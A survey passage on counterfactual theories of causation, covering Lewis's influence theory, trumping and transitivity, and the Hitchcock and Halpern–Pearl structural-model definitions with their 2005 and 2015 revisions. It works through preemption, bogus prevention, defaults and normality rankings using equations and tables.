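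Lewis also allowed a wide range of alterations. Simon Keller objected with a case in which the soldiers are not perfectly obedient and know that the sergeant is better placed to see danger. The sergeant and the major both shout "Retreat!", and the soldiers retreat because the sergeant's order tells them they are in danger. If the sergeant had shouted anything else, they would have obeyed the major and retreated anyway. Lewis replied that we may hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is a time to obey the sergeant. Given that thought, different orders from the sergeant would have led to different responses, even though those orders would not actually have prompted the thought.

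Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, concludes that the new theory makes causation partly a matter of context. What would have happened under each alteration may be objective, but whether we call the resulting pattern causation depends on which possibilities we take seriously. Lewis welcomed this in some cases. Suppose two opaque objects lie one above the other in sunlight, and either alone would cast the same shadow on the ground. We can say that the upper one casts the shadow, since no light reaches the lower one, or that it doesn't, since the ground would have been dark anyway. Lewis thought we hesitate because we are unsure whether to consider far-fetched ways for light to get past the lower object. Sayan (2019), in *Casting a Shadow on Lewis's Theory of Causation*, argues instead that we can identify the object responsible, and that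 the case is a counterexample to the influence theory.

Some causes seem to have no influence at all. Collins reports an example, due to Jacob Rosen, in which Merlin can cast only one spell and only at noon. His spell still causes the transformation, but there are no alternative spells for the transformation to vary with. Lewis allowed alterations that could not have come about, so he might ask us to imagine a different spell anyway. That reply fails if there is only one spell under the laws of magic. Yablo's Smart Rock, already a counterexample to the appeal to fragile events, raises a similar problem for influence.

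### Rain before a forest fire

The theory also seems to count too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain falls in April and lightning sets a forest alight in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. The rain influences when the fire happens, so the theory counts it as a cause of the fire. Bennett thought that no theory should persuade us that delaying a forest fire is causing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the example with December rain and a February fire.

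Lewis accepted that a delayer, an event that postpones another, is a cause of the event it postpones. His example is Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw, whose wounds doctors treated so that he would live to be hanged. Lewis called the doctors the hangman's accomplices and counted their work among the causes of Kelly's actual death. This reverses his 1986 view of the doctor who postpones a death. He now explained our reluctance to call delayers causes by saying that a delayer both prevents an event and causes it. It prevents an earlier version of the event, which would have prevented the later one. People who assume they must choose between the two descriptions choose "prevented".

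Hall gives an independent argument that the April rain was a cause of the June fire. One cause of the fire was the presence of a forest full of flammable material, and the forest was there in June partly because the rain had saved it in May. If causation is transitive, the rain was also a cause of the fire. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of these steps, and needs a better reason than that the conclusion sounds odd.

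This is a fair defence in the case of the rain, but it works less well for Lewis's own example of the man who eats dinner before drinking poison. The dinner has more than a negligible influence on the death, and Collins suggests that this was already a counterexample to the new theory. Lewis could count the dinner as a cause, as he did the doctors' work, but in 1986 he had rejected fragile events partly because they would make the dinner a cause.

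### Is trumping really preemption?

Some philosophers doubt that trumping is a separate kind of case. Hitchcock, in *Trumping and contrastive causation* (2011), finds little reason to regard it as preemption. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping* (2015), argues that trumping seems distinctive only because the stories leave out how one cause overrides the other.

She imagines a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first lock command of the day. Remote control A sends a command at six in the morning, and remote control B sends one at noon. If the circuit registers A's command at six and makes any later command ineffective, B's command is inactive from the start, and the case is one of early preemption. If the circuit instead lets both commands stand until midnight and then checks which came first, both processes reach the safe, and each is enough to lock it. Bernstein calls this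 "asymmetric overdetermination" and regards B's command as an unusual kind of cause, although only A's command makes an actual contribution.

The same distinction applies to the officers. If the soldiers can see both of them beforehand, they already know whose order to follow, and the sergeant's order is ineffective from the start. If the officers are out of sight and the soldiers decide only after hearing both orders, then on Bernstein's view both orders are causes.

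Bernstein's argument is stronger for the safe and the soldiers than for the wizards. To apply it to the wizards, she treats their spells as processes extended in time, but Lewis stipulates that nothing happens between a spell and its effect. Her conclusion about late decisions is also debatable. In another of her examples, Suzy and Billy apply for the last place on a course, and at midnight a computer gives it to Suzy because she applied first. Bernstein agrees that Suzy's request is the better candidate for what filled the place, but holds that a rule can't by itself stop Billy's request from being a cause. A defender of trumping can reply that this rule does stop it from being one.

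If Bernstein is right about late decisions, the sergeant's order is a cause, as quasi-dependence implies. Lewis's other objections to quasi-dependence would still apply, because they don't rely on trumping.

### The hiker, the boulder and transitivity

Lewis still needed chains in his influence theory. Suppose a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain and will take control if he is going to do anything else. Jones does what she wants on his own, so she does not intervene. His initial brain state causes his behaviour but does not influence it, because any other initial state would have led her to produce the same behaviour. Once she has decided not to intervene, however, it is too late for her to step in. Jones's initial state influences this later situation, which includes her decision, and the later situation influences what he does.

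Allowing such chains keeps causation transitive, so the boulder still counts as a cause of the hiker's walking on. The second link in that chain, from the ducking to the walking on, is double prevention, since the ducking prevents a collision that would have stopped the hiker. In a similar example from Michael McDermott, a dog bites off a right-handed man's right forefinger shortly before he sets off a bomb, so he pushes the button with his left hand. The example raises the question of whether the bite caused the explosion, since the bite caused him to use his left hand and his doing so caused the explosion.

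Lewis said yes. He described these cases as contests between two sides, Black and Red. Black makes a move, Red counters it, and Red wins. Lewis held that Black's move is a cause of Red's victory because it acts as a switch that selects how Red wins. People resist this because Red would have won anyway, but anyone who accepts preemption has already agreed that an effect need not depend on its cause. Lewis also thought he was following historians, who trace a chain of causes and conclude that the first event caused the last. Over long periods, they could seldom establish what would have happened without the first event.

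Hitchcock argues that this would make our powers of judgment oddly uneven. To find a chain in the case of a preempting assassin, we have to imagine a bullet vanishing in mid-air, which takes philosophical training, yet everyone sees at once that the assassin caused the death. With the boulder, the intermediate event is obvious because the story mentions the ducking, yet people deny that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. If our judgments followed chains, we would expect the opposite. Hitchcock instead holds fixed the fact that the backup assassin did not shoot. The victim would then have lived if the first assassin had not fired. Because this explanation doesn't rely on transitivity, it removes Lewis's main reason for wanting causation to be transitive.

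Some apparent counterexamples have a less drastic explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Douglas Ehring, in which Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites nearby material. Paul argues that the salts caused the flame to be purple, but the flame's touching the material caused the ignition. These are different aspects of the flame, so no chain connects the salts to the ignition. This reply does not work for the boulder case, because the same ducking is both the effect of the boulder and the cause of the hiker's walking on.

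### Dependence and production

Hall's distinction between dependence and production offers another way out. Hall identifies five principles that he thinks are all true of causation in some sense. Three of them hold for production:

- Causation is transitive.
- Causes are connected to their effects by continuous sequences of intermediate causes.
- The causal structure of a process depends only on its intrinsic character and the laws of nature.

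The other two hold for dependence:

- Counterfactual dependence between distinct events is enough for causation.
- The failure of an event to occur can be a cause or an effect.

Hall argues that counterfactual theories need the principles about production to deal with preemption, but that those principles conflict with the ones about dependence in cases of double prevention. No theory of a single causal relation can satisfy all five.

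On this view, the boulder did not cause the hiker to keep walking in either sense of "cause". The hiker would have kept walking without the boulder, so the walking does not depend on it. The boulder did not produce the walking either, because the ducking contributed only by preventing a collision. Production can therefore be transitive without implying that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Bennett's rain did not produce the forest fire either, which may be why calling the rain a cause sounds wrong.

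The drawback is that a counterfactual definition then covers only half of causation. Production needs a different analysis, and Collins reports that Hall later suggested basing one on regularities, the approach that Lewis's 1973 theory had largely displaced. Collins also reports Lewis's objection to the split. Some trains have air brakes, which work by double prevention, and others have vacuum brakes, which work by production. When a passenger pulls the emergency cord and the train stops, we can know that the pull caused the stop without finding out which kind of brakes the train has. Schaffer observed that a gun's trigger also typically works by double prevention, yet nobody concludes that pulling it causes the gun to fire only in some secondary sense.

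## The Halpern–Pearl definition and its revisions, 2001–2015

Lewis tested for causation by changing one event and working out what would have followed. Around 2000, Hitchcock and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl began testing for it by changing one event while holding certain others fixed. This method handles early and late preemption without chains of dependence. It is hard to specify which events may be held fixed and at what values, and the Halpern–Pearl rule for this has changed twice since 2001.

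### Active routes

Hitchcock starts from a pair of assassins much like Lewis's. A trainee shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Let T be 1 if the trainee shoots, S be 1 if the supervisor shoots, and V be 1 if the victim dies. The signs ¬, ∨ and ∧ mean "not", "or" and "and", so ¬ turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

- T = 1
- S = ¬T
- V = T ∨ S

In the actual story, S is 0 and V is 1. Setting T to 0 makes S equal 1, so the victim still dies and the but-for test fails. The graph of this model has two routes from T to V. The trainee's shot kills the victim by the direct route and keeps the supervisor from doing so by the route through S. These two effects cancel out. We can separate them by holding S at its actual value of 0 and setting T to 0. Then V = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, and the victim lives.

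Hitchcock's definition generalises this step. A route from X to Z is a sequence of arrows leading from X to Z. The route is *active* if Z counterfactually depends on X when every variable that lies on another route from X to Z, but not on this one, is held at its actual value. One event causes another if and only if an active route connects their variables in an appropriate model.

The model doesn't mention a bullet, so the definition would work equally well if the assassins killed by magic at a distance. The definition also isn't circular, because the equations alone determine that S must stay fixed. We don't need to know beforehand that the trainee's shot caused the supervisor to hold fire.

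The boulder comes out differently. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks and L be 1 if the hiker lives:

- F = 1
- D = F
- L = ¬F ∨ D

For the direct route from F to L, we hold D at 1, and the hiker lives whether or not the boulder falls. For the route through D, we hold nothing fixed, because the direct route has no variables between F and L. Without the boulder, the hiker still lives. Neither route is active, so the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive.

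Adding one variable reverses this result. Let N be 1 if the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck, so that N = F and L = ¬N ∨ D. If we hold N at 1 and set F to 0, the hiker sees no falling boulder, doesn't duck and dies, so the route through D is now active. Hitchcock replies that this model is inappropriate, because we have to imagine a boulder that never fell appearing in front of someone's face. He says an appropriate model must imply no false counterfactuals, must not treat parts or versions of one event as cause and effect, and must leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously. The result here depends entirely on the last requirement, which he admits is pragmatic.

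The definition fails in cases of symmetric overdetermination. If two stones break a window together, there is only one route from each throw to the breaking and nothing to hold fixed, so neither throw counts as a cause. Hitchcock therefore sketched a weaker test, which lets us set variables off the route to values they did not actually have, as long as every variable on the route after the cause keeps its actual value. He granted that this version was less intuitive. Halpern and Pearl built their definition around a similar permission.

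### The three clauses

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2001) distinguish a model M from its context u, the values of the exogenous variables. Only endogenous variables can be causes. If the presence of oxygen is part of the context, for example, it can't count as a cause of a fire. The formula [X ← 0]φ means that φ would hold after an intervention setting X to 0, where X may be one variable or several. The symbol ⊨ means "makes true".

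X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if and only if it satisfies three clauses, AC1, AC2 and AC3. AC2 requires that we can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find alternative values x′ for X and w′ for W that satisfy both (a) and (b).

| Clause | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AC1 | (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ | The cause and the effect both actually happened. |
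| AC2(a) | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ | With W set to w′, changing X removes the effect. |
| AC2(b) | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z | With W set to w′ and X left as it was, the effect still happens, even if we put any variables in Z back to their actual values z*. |
| AC3 | No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2 | The cause contains nothing superfluous. |

Roughly, Z contains the process that leads from cause to effect, and W contains the other variables. Clause (a) applies the but-for test under a special circumstance, which Halpern and Pearl call a contingency. Clause (b) limits the choice of contingency, because too free a choice could make almost anything look like a cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if lighting a match caused a fire, then lighting the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

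The effect φ can be any combination of statements about the variables. This allows a new treatment of Bennett's example, in which April rain delayed a forest fire from May to June. In the journal version of *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl use one variable for the fire, with the values "none", "May" and "June". The rain is then a cause of the fire's being in June, since without it the forest would have burned in May. It is not a cause of there being a fire in May or June. A dry April would lead to no fire only in a contingency without storms, and in that contingency a wet April would lead to no fire either, so clause (b) fails. This answer fits Bennett's judgment better than Lewis's did, and it explains why someone might be tempted to disagree with Bennett.

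### Suzy and Billy in five equations

Let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, BH for Billy's rock hitting the bottle while it is intact, and BS for the bottle shattering:

- ST = 1
- BT = 1
- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

The fourth equation encodes that Suzy's rock arrives first. To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we put BT in W and set it to 0. To test Billy's, we do the same with ST.

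| Setting | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy, clause (a): neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy, clause (b): only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy, clause (a): neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy, clause (b): only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billy, clause (b), with BH put back to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

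Suzy's throw passes because SH and BH already have their actual values in her clause (b) row, so restoring either one changes nothing. Billy's throw fails in the last row because his rock did not actually hit the bottle, and when we restore that fact, his throw alone doesn't break it.

No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. His throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so BH must be in Z, and clause (b) must hold with BH put back to 0. The bottle then shatters only if SH is 1. But Billy's throw doesn't affect SH, so SH is also 1 when we test clause (a), and the clause fails because the bottle still shatters.

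The result depends on including SH and BH. A model with only the two throws and the equation BS = ST ∨ BT treats the children identically, so the definition counts both throws as causes. Halpern and Pearl conclude that anyone who wants to call one event rather than another the cause needs a variable whose value would differ depending on which one it was. They compare this to a trial in which the side where a bullet entered the body shows who fired it.

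Halpern and Pearl considered giving BS separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock", but said that this "borders on cheating". Including BH could raise a similar suspicion that the model already contains the answer, so they also built a model that applies the same two rules at every moment. A rock hits the bottle if someone's throw arrives and the bottle is not already broken, and the bottle is broken if it was broken before or a rock hits it now. No variable in this model records whose rock it was, but Suzy's throw still meets the definition of a cause and Billy's still does not.

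The definition also doesn't rely on fragile events. Suppose Joe couldn't drink his chocolate cocktail from the bottle that night because the bottle broke. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause of Joe's not drinking from it, even though Billy's rock would have had the same consequence at the same time and in the same way.

### Two fires

Now suppose that two fires reach a house together and either would have burned it down. Halpern and Pearl's own example has two arsonists dropping matches in a dry forest, but the equations are the same. F1 and F2 stand for the fires and H for the burning of the house:

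- F1 = 1
- F2 = 1
- H = F1 ∨ F2

Neither fire passes the but-for test, since H stays at 1 if we remove only one of them. To test the first fire, we put F2 in W and set it to 0. The house then survives if F1 = 0, satisfying clause (a), and burns if F1 = 1, satisfying clause (b). The first fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Billy's throw failed a test of the same form because we could restore his rock's actual miss. Here both fires reached the house, so there is no similar miss to restore.

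This agrees with the courts and with Shaffer's view of the table and the rope. But the definition gives the same list of causes when both fires are needed to burn the house (H = F1 ∧ F2). Halpern and Pearl accepted this, and held that the two cases differ in what would count as a good explanation of the fire.

Their clause (b) is also more permissive than Hitchcock's weaker test. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine counts the votes before the measure passes. Testing the first vote means setting the second to 0, which lowers the machine's total from 2 to 1. The total lies on the route from the first vote to the result, and Hitchcock's test forbids changes along that route, so under his test neither vote is a cause. Halpern and Pearl require only that the measure still pass, which it does whether the total is 1 or is reset to 2. Under Pearl's earlier definition,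 based on what he called a causal beam, nothing in this case counts as a cause.

### The major and the sergeant

Halpern and Pearl's treatment of trumping shows how much can depend on a single variable. Let M be the major's order and S the sergeant's, each with the value 1 for "advance", −1 for "retreat" and 0 for silence. The soldiers' action A follows the major unless the major is silent:

- M = 1
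- S = 1
- A = M if M ≠ 0, and otherwise A = S

The major's order passes the but-for test, because the soldiers would have retreated if the major had told them to. The sergeant's order passes the longer test, because when M is set to 0, the soldiers advance if the sergeant orders them to and stand still if the sergeant is silent. Both orders are therefore causes. Halpern and Pearl call this the most obvious model of the story, and say that their intuition doesn't completely agree with Lewis and Schaffer's.

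They then add a variable SE for the sergeant's *effective* order. It equals S if the major is silent and 0 if the major gives any order, and the soldiers follow SE when the major is silent. When we test the sergeant's order again with M set to 0, clause (b) allows us to restore SE to its actual value, 0. The soldiers then do nothing even though the sergeant has told them to advance, so the sergeant's order fails the test and only the major's is a cause.

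Halpern and Pearl also describe a third possibility, in which the soldier first checks whether the two orders conflict and, if they don't, listens only to the sergeant, whose accent is easier to follow. The sergeant would then be the cause. They argue that the original story is ambiguous and that each model describes a different way soldiers might pay attention. They deny that this is tinkering with the model to get a desired answer.

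This is a good reply for the soldiers, and it anticipates Bernstein's complaint about trumping stories, but it is weaker for the wizards. Halpern and Pearl use the same structure for the wizards as for the rocks, with variables for whether Merlin's spell and Morgana's spell are effective. But the story allows no events between a spell and the transformation into a frog, so it is unclear what an intervention on "effective" would change. A variable that records which spell was effective is also close to one that records whether the bottle was "shattered by Suzy's rock".

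### The loaded gun

Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case in which the 2001 definition gives the wrong answer. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead. With D for the death, the equation is D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, and the actual values are A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. C's shot is plainly a cause of the death, but the definition also wrongly counts A's loading of B's gun, which nobody fired.

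But we may put both B and C in W and consider the contingency in which B shoots and C does not.

| Setting | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Clause (a): A doesn't load; set B to 1 and C to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Clause (b), 2001: A loads; set B to 1 and C to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Passes |
| Clause (b), 2005: A loads; set C to 0 and leave B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails |

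The contingency supplies the missing half of a process that never took place. The 2005 version prevents this by requiring the effect to survive not only when all of W has its new values, but also when any part of W does:

- AC2(b), 2005: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

If we remove C's shot and leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause. Suzy's throw still passes, because BT was the only variable in W and leaving it alone reproduces what actually happened.

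Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that under the 2001 definition a cause is always the value of a single variable. The 2005 revision unintentionally removed this property, so two values can form a cause together although neither is a cause alone. Halpern (2008) showed this in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. He and Pearl had thought that the property still held.

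The 2005 revision may not have been necessary. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) returns to the 2001 definition and adds one variable to the model, E = A ∧ B, for B's firing a loaded gun, so that D = E ∨ C. E was actually 0, and resetting it to 0 in clause (b) saves the prisoner, just as restoring Billy's miss saves the bottle, so A's loading is no longer a cause. Halpern proved that whenever something is a cause under the 2001 definition but not under the 2005 one, we can add variables that preserve every relation among the old ones, so that it is not a cause under the 2001 definition either.

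The added variables may have no natural meaning, though. In work that uses causal models to trace software errors, the program's specification determines the variables, so researchers can't add others. Halpern also showed that adding variables in this conservative way can switch the verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, unless the definition takes account of normality, meaning how typical each situation is.

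### Only actual values

The 2005 definition also had counterexamples. In one, from the philosopher Brad Weslake, a lamp lights if at least two of three switches are in the same position. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on because B and C match, and A seems irrelevant. The definition still counts A's position as a cause, because it allows A to be tested in the contingency where B is at 1. The lamp is then on because A matches B, and moving A to 0 would turn it off.

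Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem in elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters don't count as causes of A's victory. But they do count as causes if there is a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, the result would have been 9 votes for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. If one of B's two voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied, so this voter's support for B counts as a cause of A's win.

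All these contingencies involve things that did not happen, such as B firing the gun or eight voters changing their minds. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, therefore forbids them. When people argue that Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle, he observes, they point to what actually happened: her rock hit it and his didn't. In his new version of AC2, we may hold any set of variables fixed, but only at their actual values w:

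- AC2, 2015: for some set W with actual values w, and some alternative value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.

Clause (b) is no longer needed, since setting X and W to the values they already have can't remove the effect.

If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, then SH is 0 and BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we instead set BT to 0, Suzy's rock hits the bottle whichever variables we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause. In the loaded gun example, A's action makes no difference when B is 0, but the prisoner would have lived without C's shot, so C's shot is a cause and A's action is not. Switch A and the voters for B are not causes either. The definition distinguishes the two officers even in the simple model without the variable SE, because changing the sergeant's order never changes what the soldiers do while the major's order stays at "advance".

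Halpern's new definition is close to Hitchcock's, but it doesn't test one route at a time. Suppose that a single switch feeds two wires and either wire can light a lamp. The lamp would have been dark if the switch had been off, so the switch passes the but-for test. Hitchcock's definition doesn't count the switch as a cause, because to test the route through one wire we must hold the other wire live, and the lamp stays on. Halpern's definition doesn't require us to hold either wire fixed, so it counts the switch as a cause.

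The change also reduces the work of finding causes. Under the 2015 definition, deciding whether one variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed set W but may take very long to find one. Computer scientists believe the problem is harder under the 2001 definition, partly because each proposed contingency must satisfy clause (b) for every subset of Z.

The 2015 definition restricts contingencies to actual values, but in the larger model it still counts the boulder's fall as a cause of the hiker's survival. The boulder's actual position in that model is a metre from the hiker's head, so the definition allows holding it there.

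### Parts of causes

A drawback of the change is that neither of the two fires is now a cause by itself. The earlier definitions showed that the first fire was a cause by setting F2 to 0, but F2 was actually 1. If we hold F2 at 1, or leave it alone, the house burns whatever we do to F1. Setting both variables to 0 saves the house, and no smaller change would, so the cause is F1 = 1 and F2 = 1 together. Halpern calls each fire *part of a cause* and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

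Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones. For example, when either of two fires is enough to burn the house, the 2015 definition counts the two fires together as a cause. Each fire is a cause under the earlier definitions because the burning depends on it once the other fire is removed. The converse is false, since the earlier definitions also count Weslake's irrelevant switch as a cause. Unlike them, the 2015 definition distinguishes the case where either fire is enough from the case where both are needed, because in the second case each fire is a full cause rather than part of one.

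In an example about pollution, the verdicts vary with the facts. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are both causes | A and B are both causes |
| 80 kg | A is a cause; B is one only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kg | Only A is a cause |
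| 50 kg | A and B are both causes | Neither is a cause alone; together they are |

In the middle row, the 2015 answer is more stable because it doesn't depend on amounts that A never dumped. But Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor there too, and he suggests leaving such cases to a separate measure of responsibility or blame. In the last row, a court that wants to hold each company liable has to accept that being part of a cause is enough for liability.

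Whether something is a cause or only part of one again depends on the choice of variables. Suppose lightning started the first fire and an arsonist's match started the second. If we add variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", and let the house burn when any of them is 1, each fire becomes a full cause, because removing either fire saves the house when "lightning only" and "match only" are held at their actual value of 0.

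If we add only the variable for "match only", N = ¬F1 ∧ F2, and write H = F1 ∨ N, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern considers this result desirable, because a modeller who includes only that variable cares only about whether the lightning was responsible. But these are the equations for Suzy and Billy, with F1 in place of SH and N in place of BH. The model represents two fires that arrived together as if the lightning's fire had preempted the match's, so the arsonist is not counted as a cause because of how the modeller chose to describe the fire.

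## Cases with the same equations and different causes, 2005–2017

Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, what caused what depends on a model's equations and the actual values of its variables. Eric Hiddleston in 2005 and Hall in 2007 published examples suggesting that no definition can correctly identify causes from this information alone. Halpern credits both with raising the underlying problem, that two situations can have the same equations and values but still seem to differ in what caused what.

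### Bogus prevention

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, adapts Hiddleston's example. An assassin with a lethal poison has a change of heart and keeps it out of the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Hitchcock finds it very odd to say that the antidote prevented the victim's death, since the victim's life was never at risk. Halpern writes that most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, though he cites no survey.

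Now compare a forest that burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, where either alone would have been enough.

| | Forest | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| First variable | L = 1: lightning strikes | A = 1: the bodyguard adds the antidote |
| Second variable | M = 1: the arsonist drops a match | U = 1: nobody adds poison |
| Outcome | F = L ∨ M, so F = 1: the forest burns | S = A ∨ U, so S = 1: the victim survives |

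Renaming L, M and F as A, U and S turns the first model into the second. A definition that uses only equations and values must therefore count both the lightning and the antidote as causes, or neither. Most people call the lightning a cause but not the antidote, so every such definition gets at least one case wrong.

Refining the definition can't separate these cases. The 2001 and 2005 Halpern–Pearl definitions count both the lightning and the antidote as causes, the antidote because survival would depend on it if poison were added. Under the 2015 definition, the lightning and the antidote are each only part of a cause. Hitchcock's original test for active routes correctly excludes the antidote, but only by a rule that also excludes the lightning and the match as causes of the fire.

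The absence of poison can be written as 1 because 1 and 0 are only labels in these models, and swapping them doesn't change which variables depend on which. Nothing in the equations indicates that M = 1 stands for something happening and U = 1 for nothing happening.

Lewis could have escaped this particular argument, since he had no firm opinion about whether each of two sufficient causes is a cause. Another of Hitchcock's examples closes off that escape. An assistant bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee. A friend, Buddy, then adds poison, so that the assistant will seem to have foiled an assassination. Buddy would not have added it without the antidote. Let K be 1 if Buddy keeps the poison out:

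- A = 1
- K = ¬A
- S = A ∨ K

These are the equations for the trainee assassin and the supervisor, with A replacing the trainee's shot and K replacing the supervisor's. Nearly everyone agrees that the trainee caused the death. Many people deny that the assistant caused the victim to survive, although Hitchcock reports that some disagree and many have no clear view. The forest and the coffee therefore remain the clearer pair of cases for anyone who thinks that both fires are causes.

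### Default values and self-contained networks

Hitchcock's solution adds information about which values are *defaults*. The default value of a variable is the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes, and any other value is *deviant*. People stay alive unless something kills them, so survival is the default. In the story of Lazarus, whom Jesus raises from the dead, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. Actions that require bodily movement are usually deviant.

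Hitchcock then considers the network made up of a possible cause, an effect, and every variable on a path between them. The network is *self-contained* if, when everything outside it is kept at its actual value, each variable in it takes a default value whenever all the variables in the network that directly influence it have default values. Roughly, nothing unusual happens in such a network unless something unusual happens earlier in it. Hitchcock proposes that the but-for test is correct in self-contained networks. The table applies this proposal to the difficult cases, none of which passes the but-for test.

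| Possible cause | What would have happened without it | Self-contained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee | The victim survives | Yes | Not a cause |
| Assistant's antidote | Buddy adds no poison and the victim survives | Yes | Not a cause |
| Boulder rolling towards the hiker | The hiker neither ducks nor dies | Yes | Not a cause |
| Lightning, with the match also dropped | The forest burns | No | Undecided |
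| Trainee's shot | The supervisor shoots and the victim dies | No | Undecided |

For the undecided cases, Hitchcock uses an earlier definition, such as Halpern and Pearl's, which counts the lightning and the trainee's shot as causes. The boulder still doesn't count as a cause in the larger model, which has a variable for whether it is a metre from the hiker's head, so Hitchcock no longer has to reject that model as inappropriate.

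Defaults also offer another way to handle late preemption. Suppose two people poison a victim's coffee at noon, one with a poison that kills within an hour and the other with one that takes between one and two hours. The victim is dead by one o'clock. The default at two o'clock is whatever state the victim was in at one, so being dead at two is now a default value. Without the slow poison the victim would still be dead at two, so the network connecting the slow poison to the victim's state at two is self-contained and the slow poison is not a cause. This approach needs no variable like the one for Billy's rock hitting the intact bottle.

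An anonymous referee found a counterexample to Hitchcock's proposal. The coffee does contain poison, and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise it. If either had added none, the other's antidote would still have saved the victim, so both networks are self-contained and, under the proposal, neither bodyguard caused the survival. Yet the victim would have died if neither had acted. Hitchcock replies that people are less sure about this case than about one with two poisoners. He also argues that the first antidote to reach the coffee does all the neutralising, so a more detailed model would identify one bodyguard as the cause. This second reply fails if the bodyguards add their antidotes at the same time.

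The choice of defaults is also open to dispute. Hitchcock notes that a physiologist, who knows how much work a body does to stay alive, might regard death as the default. The network from the antidote to the survival would then not be self-contained, because the victim would be alive, a deviant state, even without the antidote. The fallback definition would apply, and under it the antidote would be a cause.

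### Ranking situations by normality

Halpern objects that a variable often has no fixed default. Suppose that Billy is in hospital and his own doctor forgets to treat him. Any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have treated him, and the 2005 definition counts all 100 omissions as causes of his still being ill the next day. Halpern and Pearl had allowed modellers to exclude far-fetched contingencies, but whether a contingency is reasonable depends on what actually happened. The seventh doctor treating Billy is not far-fetched in itself, and if Billy had been that doctor's patient, that doctor's omission would have been the cause.

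Halpern therefore ranks complete situations, or *worlds*, by how normal they are. A world of rank 0 is reasonably normal, and worlds with higher ranks are less so. He keeps the 2005 definition but adds a condition to clause (a), the but-for test under a contingency. At least one world with the changed cause and the contingency must be at least as normal as the actual world. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change the exceptional things that led to it rather than the routine ones. If someone leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, people blame the traffic, not the time the person left.

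In the hospital case, the actual world has rank 2 because Billy's own doctor did not treat him. The world where his doctor treats him has rank 1, so his doctor's omission is a cause. A world where someone else's doctor treats him has rank 3, so the other doctors' omissions are not causes.

For the antidote, Halpern supposes that people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use the same ranks. Both papers conclude that the antidote is not a cause, because the world needed for clause (a), where the coffee contains poison but no antidote, is less normal than the actual one. The ranks they give do not support this conclusion:

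| World | Rank in both papers | A ranking that works |
|---|---|---|
| Neither poison nor antidote | 0 | 0 |
| Antidote only (the actual world) | 1 | 1 |
| Poison only (needed for clause (a)) | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |

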